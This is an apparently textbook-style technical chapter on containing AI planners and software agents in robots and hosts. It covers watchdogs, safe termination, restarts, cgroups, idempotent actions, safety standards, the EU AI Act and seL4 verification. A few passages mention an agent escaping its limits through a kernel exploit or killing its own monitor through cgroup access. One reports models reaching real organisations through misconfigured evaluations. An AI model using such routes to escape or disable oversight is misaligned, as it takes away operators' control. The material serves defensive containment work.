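The fallback and the decision module need guaranteed resources even when the AI works perfectly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that safety depends on both running in every control cycle. If an operating-system fault crashes either one, the system loses that protection. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared failure in scheduling, memory or power can disable the AI and its safeguards together.

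Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor to separate the network from the fallback controller and decision module. On the pendulum's board, the network ran under Linux with three processor cores and 2 GB of memory. The fallback and decision module ran on a separate core with 256 MB, under a small real-time operating system. The rover's safety software was larger and needed two cores.

On a single core, the fallback has to fit into the schedule. Suppose the robot's decision module and fallback together need 0.5 ms in every 10 ms, at the highest priority. In normal operation, the collision check would finish within 36 ms instead of 34 ms, still inside its 50 ms deadline. But if both critical tasks ran for as long as their conservative estimates allow, the check could take 55 ms and miss the deadline. Reducing the planner's budget from 9 ms to 8 ms would lower this worst case to 49.5 ms. The planner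 would then overrun its budget slightly more often, so the fallback would have to take over more often too.

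## Terminating a component and recovering

A fallback controller keeps the robot safe while its planner is stuck but doesn't repair the planner, so the system usually has to terminate the planner and start a new copy. Terminating it carelessly can do further damage, because the planner may be holding a lock or be halfway through an update.

### What the platform takes back

Platforms can terminate software at several levels. The smallest is a job, such as the analysis of one camera image. A thread shares memory with the other threads in its process, while each process has its own memory. A container holds a group of processes, and a virtual machine holds a whole operating system.

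| What ends | What the platform reclaims | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Job | The processor time it would still have used | The task's memory and locks, half-finished data |
| Thread | Its stack (memory for current function calls) | Locks, other memory, open files |
| Process | Private memory, open files | Child processes, shared memory, half-written files |
| Container | All its processes and their private memory | Attached storage, work on other machines |
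| Virtual machine | The guest system's memory and virtual devices | Virtual disks, work on other machines |

Terminating a larger unit leaves less behind on the computer, but the unit takes longer to restart, and terminating it also stops more software that was working properly. Effects outside the computer, such as a sent email, remain whatever the size of the unit.

### Why killing a thread is unsafe

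Suppose the planner and the collision check are threads in one process and share a map protected by a lock. The system kills the planner while it is updating an obstacle's position, after it has changed the x coordinate but not the y coordinate. If the system then releases the lock, the collision check reads a position where the obstacle never was; otherwise, it waits forever for the lock.

When Java's Thread.stop method stopped a thread, it released the locks the thread held, even if the thread was partway through changing the data they protected. According to OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), other threads could then use the damaged data, and the program might not fail until hours or days later. In theory, programmers could catch the exception that stopped the thread and repair the data, but the exception could occur almost anywhere in the code, and a second one could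 interrupt the repair. Java's developers advised against the method from 1998 and, as OpenJDK's *Release Note* records, removed it in version 26.

Windows does not release the locks a thread holds when that thread is terminated. Microsoft's *TerminateThread function (processthreadsapi.h)* warns that if a thread is terminated while allocating memory from the process's heap, the heap lock is not released. Other threads that need memory from that heap can then hang.

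OpenJDK instead recommends cooperative stopping, in which a thread regularly checks a variable and exits in an orderly way once another thread has set it. The planner could check between the layers of its neural network, when it holds no locks. A separate call can wake a thread that is waiting for input. Neither method helps when a thread is stuck in a loop that never checks the variable, and OpenJDK concedes that no technique works in general.

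The programming language Ada lets one task abort another but delays the abort during certain operations. The Ada Reference Manual's *Abort of a Task* lists these, including protected actions (exclusive operations on shared data) and the clean-up code of certain objects. If the planner changes two coordinates in the map in a protected action, the abort takes effect only after both have changed. Ada also aborts the tasks that depend on the aborted one.

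This protection has gaps. An abort can interrupt an ordinary assignment and leave an invalid value, and it can't stop a planner that loops forever inside a protected action. On a single processor, the Ada Reference Manual's *Preemptive Abort* requires the abort to take effect as soon as the task leaves the operation that delays it, so designers should keep these operations short.

### What a process boundary solves

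If the planner runs in its own process, terminating that process also discards the planner's half-finished private data. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *_Exit(3p)*, part of a standard for Unix-like systems, requires the system to close the process's files and release its memory mappings, however the process ends. The system doesn't save output still in the process's own buffers, so the last lines of a log may be missing when engineers look for the fault.

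Terminating a process that shares memory with others can cause the same problems as terminating a thread. According to the Linux manual page *pthread_mutexattr_setrobust(3)*, if a process terminates while holding a lock, the lock stays locked forever by default. Developers can instead use a robust lock, which the next process can acquire with a warning that the data may be inconsistent. That process has to repair the data and mark the lock as consistent. If it releases the lock without marking it as consistent, no process can acquire it again.

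A robust lock only reports possible damage, so developers still have to write the repair code. Avoiding half-finished updates is often easier. The planner can write its changes to a spare copy of the map and then change a single number that identifies the current copy. If the planner terminates at any point, the collision check still finds a complete map. Programs can protect files similarly by writing a new file and then renaming it to replace the old one.

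A coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University advises against forcibly ending threads or processes. This is good advice for routine shutdowns, but force may be the only way to stop a component that ignores requests to exit. Designers should therefore plan how to repair any damage that forced termination causes.

Devices and remote services can remain in an unsafe state after the process controlling them ends. A motor may keep turning at the last speed it received, and a booking service may hold an incomplete order. A forced exit can also take time. Microsoft notes that the Windows call to terminate a process starts the termination and returns immediately, but the process can't exit until its pending input and output have completed or been cancelled. If a supervisor starts a replacement without waiting for the old process to exit, two planners could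 send commands to the same robot arm.

### From a missed signal to a restart

The usual sequence has six steps. The times below are illustrative and assume that the robot's planner runs in its own process.

1. **Detect the failure.** A watchdog is a timer that a component must reset regularly. The planner resets it after every completed plan, and it expires after 100 ms without a reset.
2. **Stop new work.** The system sends the planner no more images and ignores any late commands. The fallback controller already took over when the first command failed to arrive.
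3. **Request a clean exit.** The planner gets 100 ms to release its locks and save what it needs.
4. **Force the exit.** If the planner is still running, the system kills it and waits for confirmation that it is gone, which takes 20 ms.
5. **Reclaim and repair.** The system frees shared memory, checks the map and resets devices, which takes another 20 ms.
6. **Restart or stay down.** The system starts a new planner or leaves the fallback controller in charge.

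The watchdog needs a fairly long limit because of the planner's time budget. As calculated earlier, a planner job that needs 30 ms of processor time can take 80 ms to finish under its cap, so a 60 ms watchdog could kill a healthy planner because of one crowded image. The planning loop itself must also reset the timer, because a separate thread may keep resetting it while planning is stuck.

The restart takes the longest. If loading the neural network needs 0.9 s of processor time, the planner's cap of 9 ms in every 20 ms stretches this to 2 s. The whole recovery then takes about 2.2 s. A robot that brakes from 2 m/s at 1 m/s² would stop in that time. Lifting the cap during start-up would shorten the wait but could delay the collision check.

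A watchdog that runs as ordinary software fails when the operating system fails. Vehicles and robots therefore often also have a hardware watchdog, which resets the whole computer if the software stops responding.

### Restart limits and health monitors

A restart works well against temporary faults, such as a rare coincidence in timing, but if a corrupted settings file causes the crash, every new copy will crash too. A planner that ran for 5 s between crashes and took 2.2 s to recover would be unavailable 31% of the time, and the robot would keep stopping and starting. Designers therefore limit restarts, for example to three in ten minutes, and then leave the component off until somebody investigates. They can also discard the component's saved state before the second attempt, in case that state is the cause.

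ARINC 653, the avionics standard with fixed time windows, includes a health monitor. Designers specify its responses in tables before the system goes into service. When a process misses a deadline, an error handler in the same partition can stop or restart it. If the error affects the whole partition or the handler fails, the monitor can restart the partition or leave it idle. If the error affects the whole computer, the monitor can reset it or shut it down. The other partitions keep their time windows while one restarts, so a slow recovery doesn't delay them.

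In cars, AUTOSAR's watchdog manager checks a component's progress as well as whether it is still running. The component reports when it reaches certain points in its code. The manager can check how many reports arrive in a period, how long the component takes between two points, and whether it reaches the points in the right order. The order check could catch a planner that finishes on time because it skipped checking its input. If failures continue beyond a set tolerance, the manager can stop resetting the hardware watchdog timer, which then restarts the controller.

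These monitors don't judge the plan itself, so the robot still needs its shield or decision module.

### Smaller restarts and checkpoints

A restart is less disruptive if it covers only the faulty part. In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues restarted individual components of an online auction application while the rest kept running. They had moved all important data out of these components. Accounts and bids were in a database, which rolled back any interrupted transaction, and a separate store held each user's current session. Components that depended on each other had to restart as a group.

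In this design, a request to a restarting component returns an estimated wait, after which the caller can retry. Microreboots cured most of the failures that full restarts cured, about ten times faster and with about a tenth of the lost work. Candea and colleagues therefore recommend trying one at the first sign of trouble, even if it may be a false alarm.

Their method relies on web requests being short, so that a restart interrupts little work. A component with a long computation in progress needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of its state. If saving takes time *c*, failures occur once every *m* on average, and the component saves its state at intervals of *T*, the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is roughly

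*c*/*T* + *T*/(2*m*)

The second term arises because a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. The total is smallest when

*T* = √(2*cm*)

For an agent that takes 2 s to save its state and fails once every 100 minutes, the best checkpoint interval is about 155 s, and the loss is about 2.6%. The formula assumes that failures come at random times. Memory-related kills mostly happen during demanding tool calls, so saving just before such a call makes more sense. Operators should also keep an older checkpoint, because the newest may already contain the fault.

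### Moving a task to another processor

A system can move a slow task elsewhere instead of restarting it in the same place. *QFabric* (Bhattacharya and Chakraborty, 2026) tested this on the Arduino UNO Q, a board with a Linux processor and a microcontroller that runs a real-time operating system. One might expect tasks to be safe on the microcontroller when Linux is overloaded.

QFabric checks timing in windows of 20 calls and tolerates 1% late or failed calls, so one late or failed call makes a window bad. It considers moving a task only after three bad windows in a row. It then checks whether the task is allowed to move, whether the microcontroller has enough capacity, and whether the predicted time meets the deadline. If so, it stops accepting new calls, waits for running ones to finish, and switches processors. If more than one of the 120 calls in the next six windows is late or fails,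 QFabric moves the task back.

The microcontroller was a poor fallback. Each call took about 19 ms on top of the computation because it had to pass through Linux programs and a serial link. On an idle board, 95% of additions finished within 18.81 ms on the microcontroller and within 0.075 ms on Linux. The microcontroller also took 34 times as long to compute the heaviest task. When high-priority work competed for the Linux processor, the slowest 1% of calls took up to 400 ms or more on the microcontroller path, compared with 17 ms on Linux.

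Bhattacharya and Chakraborty replayed the measured times as chains of four tasks in 30 combinations of workload, load and priority. QFabric never moved a task, which was correct each time. A version that reacted to the first bad window made seven moves, all of which increased the share of late calls. It reversed five during the probation period, and the other two were still on probation when the recordings ended. The prediction step had approved all seven, so it gave little protection here.

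The 30 combinations were an easy test for Linux because the deadlines were based on the slower processor. The deadline for the whole chain was at least 96 ms, while 95% of Linux runs finished within 26.7 ms even in the worst case. The evidence for a successful move comes from one staged test on the board. An earlier release of QFabric reported a 36.6% improvement, but Bhattacharya and Chakraborty withdrew that result. The old test started a new Linux process for every call and compared a busy Linux system with an idle microcontroller.

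QFabric also can't rescue the robot's planner. It moves only small tasks without side effects, and the largest message that worked reliably was 128 bytes, far too small for a camera image. A 256-byte message made the microcontroller stop answering calls. The controller that decides on moves also runs under Linux, so it fails if Linux does. Faster shared-memory communication, or tasks that the microcontroller starts itself, might make moving tasks worthwhile. The tests covered only one board and five small programs, and QFabric doesn't guarantee deadlines.

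### Ending everything an agent has started

When a process ends under POSIX, its child processes can continue, and a system process becomes their parent. Killing only an agent's main program can therefore leave a test server or a looping script running.

On a single machine, an operator can terminate a component with Linux control groups. Heo explains that writing to the file cgroup.kill ends every process in a group and its subgroups, including processes that start during the kill. Writing to cgroup.freeze pauses them all. Paused processes can still be killed, so an operator can freeze a suspicious agent, copy its files and logs, and then end it. A deleted group may keep using some resources for a while, but no more than its limits allowed when the operator deleted it.

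Xie (2026), in *[PATCH] Documentation/cgroup-v2*, proposed a warning that anyone who can write to these files can freeze or kill every process in the group, including processes they normally lack permission to stop. An agent shouldn't have this access to a group that also contains its monitor.

Control groups don't reach work on other machines, such as a cloud job or a task that the agent has delegated to another agent. Candea and colleagues recommend granting resources through leases that expire unless the holder renews them. A delegated agent could similarly receive credentials that last five minutes and can be renewed only while its parent is running. The service that issues the credentials must enforce the expiry, because a faulty agent might ignore it.

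### Duplicate actions after a restart

Suppose an agent orders ten laptops and the host kills the agent before it records the confirmation. A new copy of the agent finds no record of the order and places another one.

The software can retry an action safely if the action is idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Setting a delivery date is idempotent, but placing an order usually isn't. A shop can make orders idempotent by accepting a unique number with each one and ignoring repeats. The agent's software must save this number before it sends the order, then use the same number after a restart. It should assign the number to the step in the task rather than calculate it from the text of the order, because the model may word the order differently the second time.

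The software also needs a log outside the agent's container. It records each action before sending it and adds the result afterwards. After a restart, the log determines what happens next:

| What the log contains | What the software does |
|---|---|
| No entry | Carries out the action |
| Action and result | Skips the action and uses the saved result |
| Action without a result | Checks with the service, or asks a person |

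Candea and colleagues suggest compensating operations for calls that aren't safe to repeat. For example, the agent's software could cancel the second laptop order. No such operation exists for a confidential email that somebody has already read, so actions like that have to be checked beforehand.

### Lost context and a different second attempt

Zheng and colleagues list three drawbacks of killing an agent and starting again, including the startup time. In their measurements, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total task time. Most of this came from the way their container software prepared large images, so other setups may be faster.

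The agent also loses its conversation with the model. Zheng and colleagues write that this context can't be saved or moved to another machine. That seems too pessimistic, because the conversation is mostly text and the software around the agent can save it after every step. TenonAgent already rebuilds the sandboxes of agents that keep everything they need in files. Running programs, such as a debugger mid-session, are much harder to save.

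Third, the agent may solve the task differently the next time. Three runs of one task made different changes to the code. If the second run starts with files left over from the first, the result could mix two incompatible solutions. The operator should either restore the original files or let the agent continue from its saved conversation. If the agent continues, the files and the conversation must come from the same moment, or the agent may rely on changes that no longer exist.

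### Pausing or killing

Because of these drawbacks, Zheng and colleagues prefer to throttle or freeze agents. This preserves their work, but a paused agent also keeps its memory, which is probably why AgentCgroup did so badly on the crowded host described earlier. It also keeps its locks, which can block others from using a database, and remote services may close its connections.

Pausing works best when a healthy component briefly needs more resources than are available. If the shortage is likely to last half an hour, it would be better to save the component's state, terminate the component and restart it later. Pausing does not help a component stuck in an endless loop, because it will still be in the loop when it resumes.

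Operators can often avoid losing an agent's work by terminating only the part that holds the resource. Zheng and colleagues found that repeated test runs could leave up to 502 MB of memory unreleased. If leftover test processes hold that memory, killing them frees it and preserves the agent's conversation. Killing the robot's planner loses less work, so the system can kill the whole process as soon as the fallback controller has taken over.

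## Testing and certifying the containment

Restarting the planner helps only if the watchdog, kernel and fallback controller all work correctly, and the budgets and monitors in earlier sections depend on similar parts. The robot's makers therefore have to check these parts more thoroughly than the planner, and often have to convince an independent assessor that the parts are reliable.

### What every component depends on

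The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. A fault there can remove protection from every component at once, because they all rely on the same kernel, timers and settings.

| Part of the trusted base | Example of a fault | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or hypervisor | It corrupts its list of ready tasks | Any task may stop, critical or not |
| Timer | The interrupt at the end of a budget never arrives | A looping planner keeps the processor |
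| Counter | It misses the accelerator's memory traffic | The planner slows the collision check without exceeding its budget |
| Monitor | It crashes and lets commands through | Unsafe commands reach the motors |
| Configuration | Somebody enters 19 ms instead of 9 ms | The collision check may never run |

In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) argues that a computer system can only be as reliable as its operating system. He cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. By that measure, an operating system with 20 million lines would contain 20,000 to 60,000 bugs, and a kernel with 10,000 lines would contain 10 to 30. Linux has about ten critical exploits a year. Agents in containers on the same Linux host share one kernel, so a single exploit could free one agent from its limits and expose all the others.

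Microkernels reduce this risk by moving drivers and file systems out of the kernel into ordinary processes, but they don't remove it. Heiser mentions critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built this way.

Researchers can test a kernel by deliberately damaging it. *Experimental Analysis of FreeRTOS Dependability through Targeted Fault Injection Campaigns* (2026) injects faults into the data structures of FreeRTOS, a small real-time operating system. Application faults can have similar effects, but less often. The paper also describes an earlier hardware monitor that checks the system bus for scheduling errors. It detects only timing problems, so it could miss corrupted kernel data as long as tasks ran on schedule.

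### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference when components with different safety levels share a computer. Piper, Winter and colleagues explain in *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection for the Assessment of AUTOSAR* that this applies to both memory and timing. The standard also strongly recommends fault injection to test the protection, but gives little guidance on how to design the experiments.

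IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, has a similar rule. According to Graydon and Bate, it allows parts of the software to have different integrity levels only if developers show "sufficient independence" between the functions. Engineers estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be without the control system, work out a tolerable failure rate, and convert that rate into an integrity level. The level determines which techniques the standard recommends, although developers can agree on alternatives with the assessor.

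Safety standards still define timing requirements loosely. Graydon and Bate found in 2013 that no common software safety standard clearly defined how much confidence in an execution time is enough. The aviation standard DO-178B, for example, required a review of worst-case timing at all but the lowest level. Its companion document accepted measurements in some cases but didn't explain which methods suited which level.

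Graydon and Bate suggest presenting mixed-criticality scheduling as a way to demonstrate isolation. Developers could then use simple measurements for the planner and more cautious methods for the collision check. That seems a better use of the research than treating "criticality" as a measure of importance, an interpretation Graydon and Bate dispute.

In aviation, DO-178C has replaced DO-178B. It requires software that separates components to have at least the software level of the most critical component it separates. AMC 20-193 in Europe and AC 20-193 in the United States add guidance for multicore processors. Applicants have to identify the interference channels, such as shared caches and memory, and verify their protection against each one. If the platform has robust partitioning, they can determine each application's worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise they have to determine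 it with all the applications running, so replacing the planner could require measuring the collision check's execution time again.

ASTM F3269, the runtime-assurance standard revised in 2021, applies a Simplex-like approach to aircraft functions that are too complex to verify by conventional means. The monitor, switch and fallback then need the assurance that the complex function lacks.

### Safeguards around an AI element

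Guidance on AI also allows a safety argument to rely partly on conventional safeguards. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The robot's collision check is a conventional function that protects people from an AI planner. If the designers replaced the check with a neural network, they would have to justify the network as part of the safety function.

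ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements ISO 26262 for AI in road vehicles. It includes architectural measures such as redundancy and monitoring, as well as measures for training data and the model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning has applicants consider whether their evidence about the network is sufficient or they need additional protection, such as monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup.

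These documents carry less weight than an established certification standard, because a technical report contains no requirements and a publicly available specification (PAS) is a provisional standard. Like a fallback controller, the conventional safeguards need their own protected time and memory.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act's Article 15, on robustness and cybersecurity, applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and safety components of certain regulated products. An ordinary coding agent is usually in neither group.

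The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use and can interrupt it, "as appropriate and proportionate", with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Killing the robot's planner wouldn't achieve this if the motors kept turning at their last speed, so the button also has to trigger the fallback controller. The robot still needs automatic protection, because at 2 m/s it travels 2 m if a person takes one second to react.

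Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. *Recital 75*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system leaves predetermined boundaries. The two articles set no maximum delay or memory limit, so developers have to derive these limits from the risks.

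The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Robots, cars and aircraft come under the rules for their own sectors instead of directly under Articles 14 and 15. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into this group. The European Commission must now add AI provisions to the machinery rules to reflect the act's requirements for high-risk systems, and these provisions must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Commission must take the same requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components.

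Under the regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. A system that just improves convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify. A neural network that checks for collisions clearly has a safety function. The planner is a harder case, because its purpose is to move the arm but its failure could injure someone.

### Making components fail on purpose

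To test containment, engineers record a run without faults, then make one component fail and compare how the others behave. They should overload each shared resource separately before combining faults. For the robot, the calculations and settings from earlier sections provide the expected results:

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The planner loops forever | The collision check finishes within 34 ms |
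| The collision check needs 16 ms | It finishes within 49 ms, and the planner later returns to its normal rate |
| The planner floods memory from a second core | The collision check still needs no more than 8 ms of processor time |
| The planner crashes while updating the map | The collision check reads a complete map |
| The planner stops responding | Braking starts within 0.2 s, and a new planner is ready after about 2.2 s |
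| Every new planner crashes | The system stops restarting it after three attempts in ten minutes |

Operators can test a host for agents by running a script that keeps launching copies of itself, a program that keeps requesting memory, and many simultaneous model calls that together would exceed the spending cap. They should check that the other agents keep working and that no test processes remain afterward.

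The collision check takes longest when all three tasks become ready together, so engineers should deliberately start the loop at that moment. A test that starts it at random times may record only shorter delays. A longest measured delay of 30 ms wouldn't prove that the 34 ms limit holds, but a delay of 35 ms would show that the calculation or its assumptions are wrong.

Passing many tests doesn't rule out rare failures. If the system failed to contain 1% of faults, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. This calculation assumes that the injected faults resemble real ones. The FreeRTOS paper cites research showing that some fast injection methods can produce error rates that are off by a factor of about ten.

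The same kind of test can show how far a platform is from certification. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) tested Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor that divides a computer into partitions, with ISO 26262 in mind. The tests identified conditions under which Jailhouse entered a faulty state.

### A perfect detection rate and a faulty monitor

Piper and colleagues tested the timing monitors in a commercial AUTOSAR operating system, using a hypothetical cruise-control system with six tasks. In one experiment, they put an infinite loop into a low-criticality task that handled the driver's accelerator input, 20 seconds into a 45-second run. Without monitoring, the loop also blocked a lower-priority task, and the car lost the driver's braking and steering inputs.

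With execution-time monitoring switched on, the operating system detected the hang in every experiment of this kind. The monitor kept the fault from affecting the braking and steering signals, which matched those in the run without faults. The accelerator input still didn't work, because the system killed the task in every period and the task hung again on its next run.

Piper and colleagues also read the monitor's source code and found eleven places worth testing. One was a timer that the system used to limit both execution time and how long a task could hold a lock. Suppose a task has 5 ms of execution time left and may hold a lock for 2 ms. When it takes the lock, the system sets the timer to the smaller value, 2 ms. When the task releases the lock, the system has to switch the timer back to the execution limit. If that step failed, the task could overrun without anything stopping it.

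They tested this interaction with loops of different lengths while the task held the lock. They also injected different lock budgets, including ones the configuration tool would have rejected. The tests uncovered a defect in the monitoring software, which the supplier acknowledged and fixed. The simple hang tests had produced perfect results on the same product, so a high detection rate for one type of fault is weak evidence of the detection rate for others.

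### What the seL4 proofs cover

Proofs can cover situations that tests miss. Researchers have proved that the C code of seL4, the small kernel with scheduling contexts, meets its specification. They have also proved that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, and on some processors the proofs extend to the compiled program. Heiser estimates that the first correctness proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code.

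In a correctly configured system, the planner can't exploit a bug in the verified kernel code to overwrite the collision check's memory. It can't exhaust the kernel's memory either, because a process must supply any memory the kernel uses on its behalf.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that the proofs depend on. The hardware has to work correctly, and so do about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code. Devices that access memory directly, as AI accelerators often do, must not overwrite the kernel. Developers have to verify the drivers for these devices or use hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach.

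The proofs provide much less assurance about timing. They cover only a single processor core, and the version of seL4 with processor-time budgets is still unverified. Heiser expected its verification to finish in 2027. Even then, a proof that the kernel handles budgets correctly won't establish how long the kernel's own operations take. The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover timing channels, through which one component can learn another's secrets by measuring delays.

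Researchers completed a sound worst-case timing analysis of an earlier seL4 version in 2011. The analysis became unusable around 2017 because nobody maintained the tool and Arm no longer published the necessary instruction times. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that his team had re-established the analysis for RISC-V, an open processor design. But *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, from his research group, Trustworthy Systems, describes the timing results as "not yet meaningful" because the analysis uses placeholder values.

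In July 2026, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues published a first order-of-magnitude estimate for the slowest kernel operation, about 21 million processor cycles, in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*. On a 1 GHz processor, that takes 21 ms, more than two periods of the robot's motor control. Realistic values could lower the estimate considerably, and designers can also forbid slow operations, such as destroying kernel objects, while the robot is running. For now, the robot's designers would have to rely on measurements of the kernel's delays.

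### Checking the configuration

The seL4 proofs cover only certain configurations, so a developer who downloads the kernel doesn't automatically get a verified one. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, also stresses system design and initialisation. A verified kernel enforces the permissions it is given, even wrong ones, so if they let the planner write to motor control's memory, the kernel will allow it.

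In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations, which suggests that a safety argument should cover configuration. Before starting an agent, operators can test a container's settings by trying forbidden connections from inside it.

Engineers should repeat the relevant tests after any change that could affect the isolation, including a new network, a kernel update, a different compiler or a changed budget. This can be slow on embedded hardware, where a new configuration may require rebuilding the software and reloading it onto the board. Piper and colleagues avoided most of this work by building all their fault injectors into the software once and switching them on or off for each experiment. The injectors can change the software's timing, so the final measurements should use the version that will go into service.
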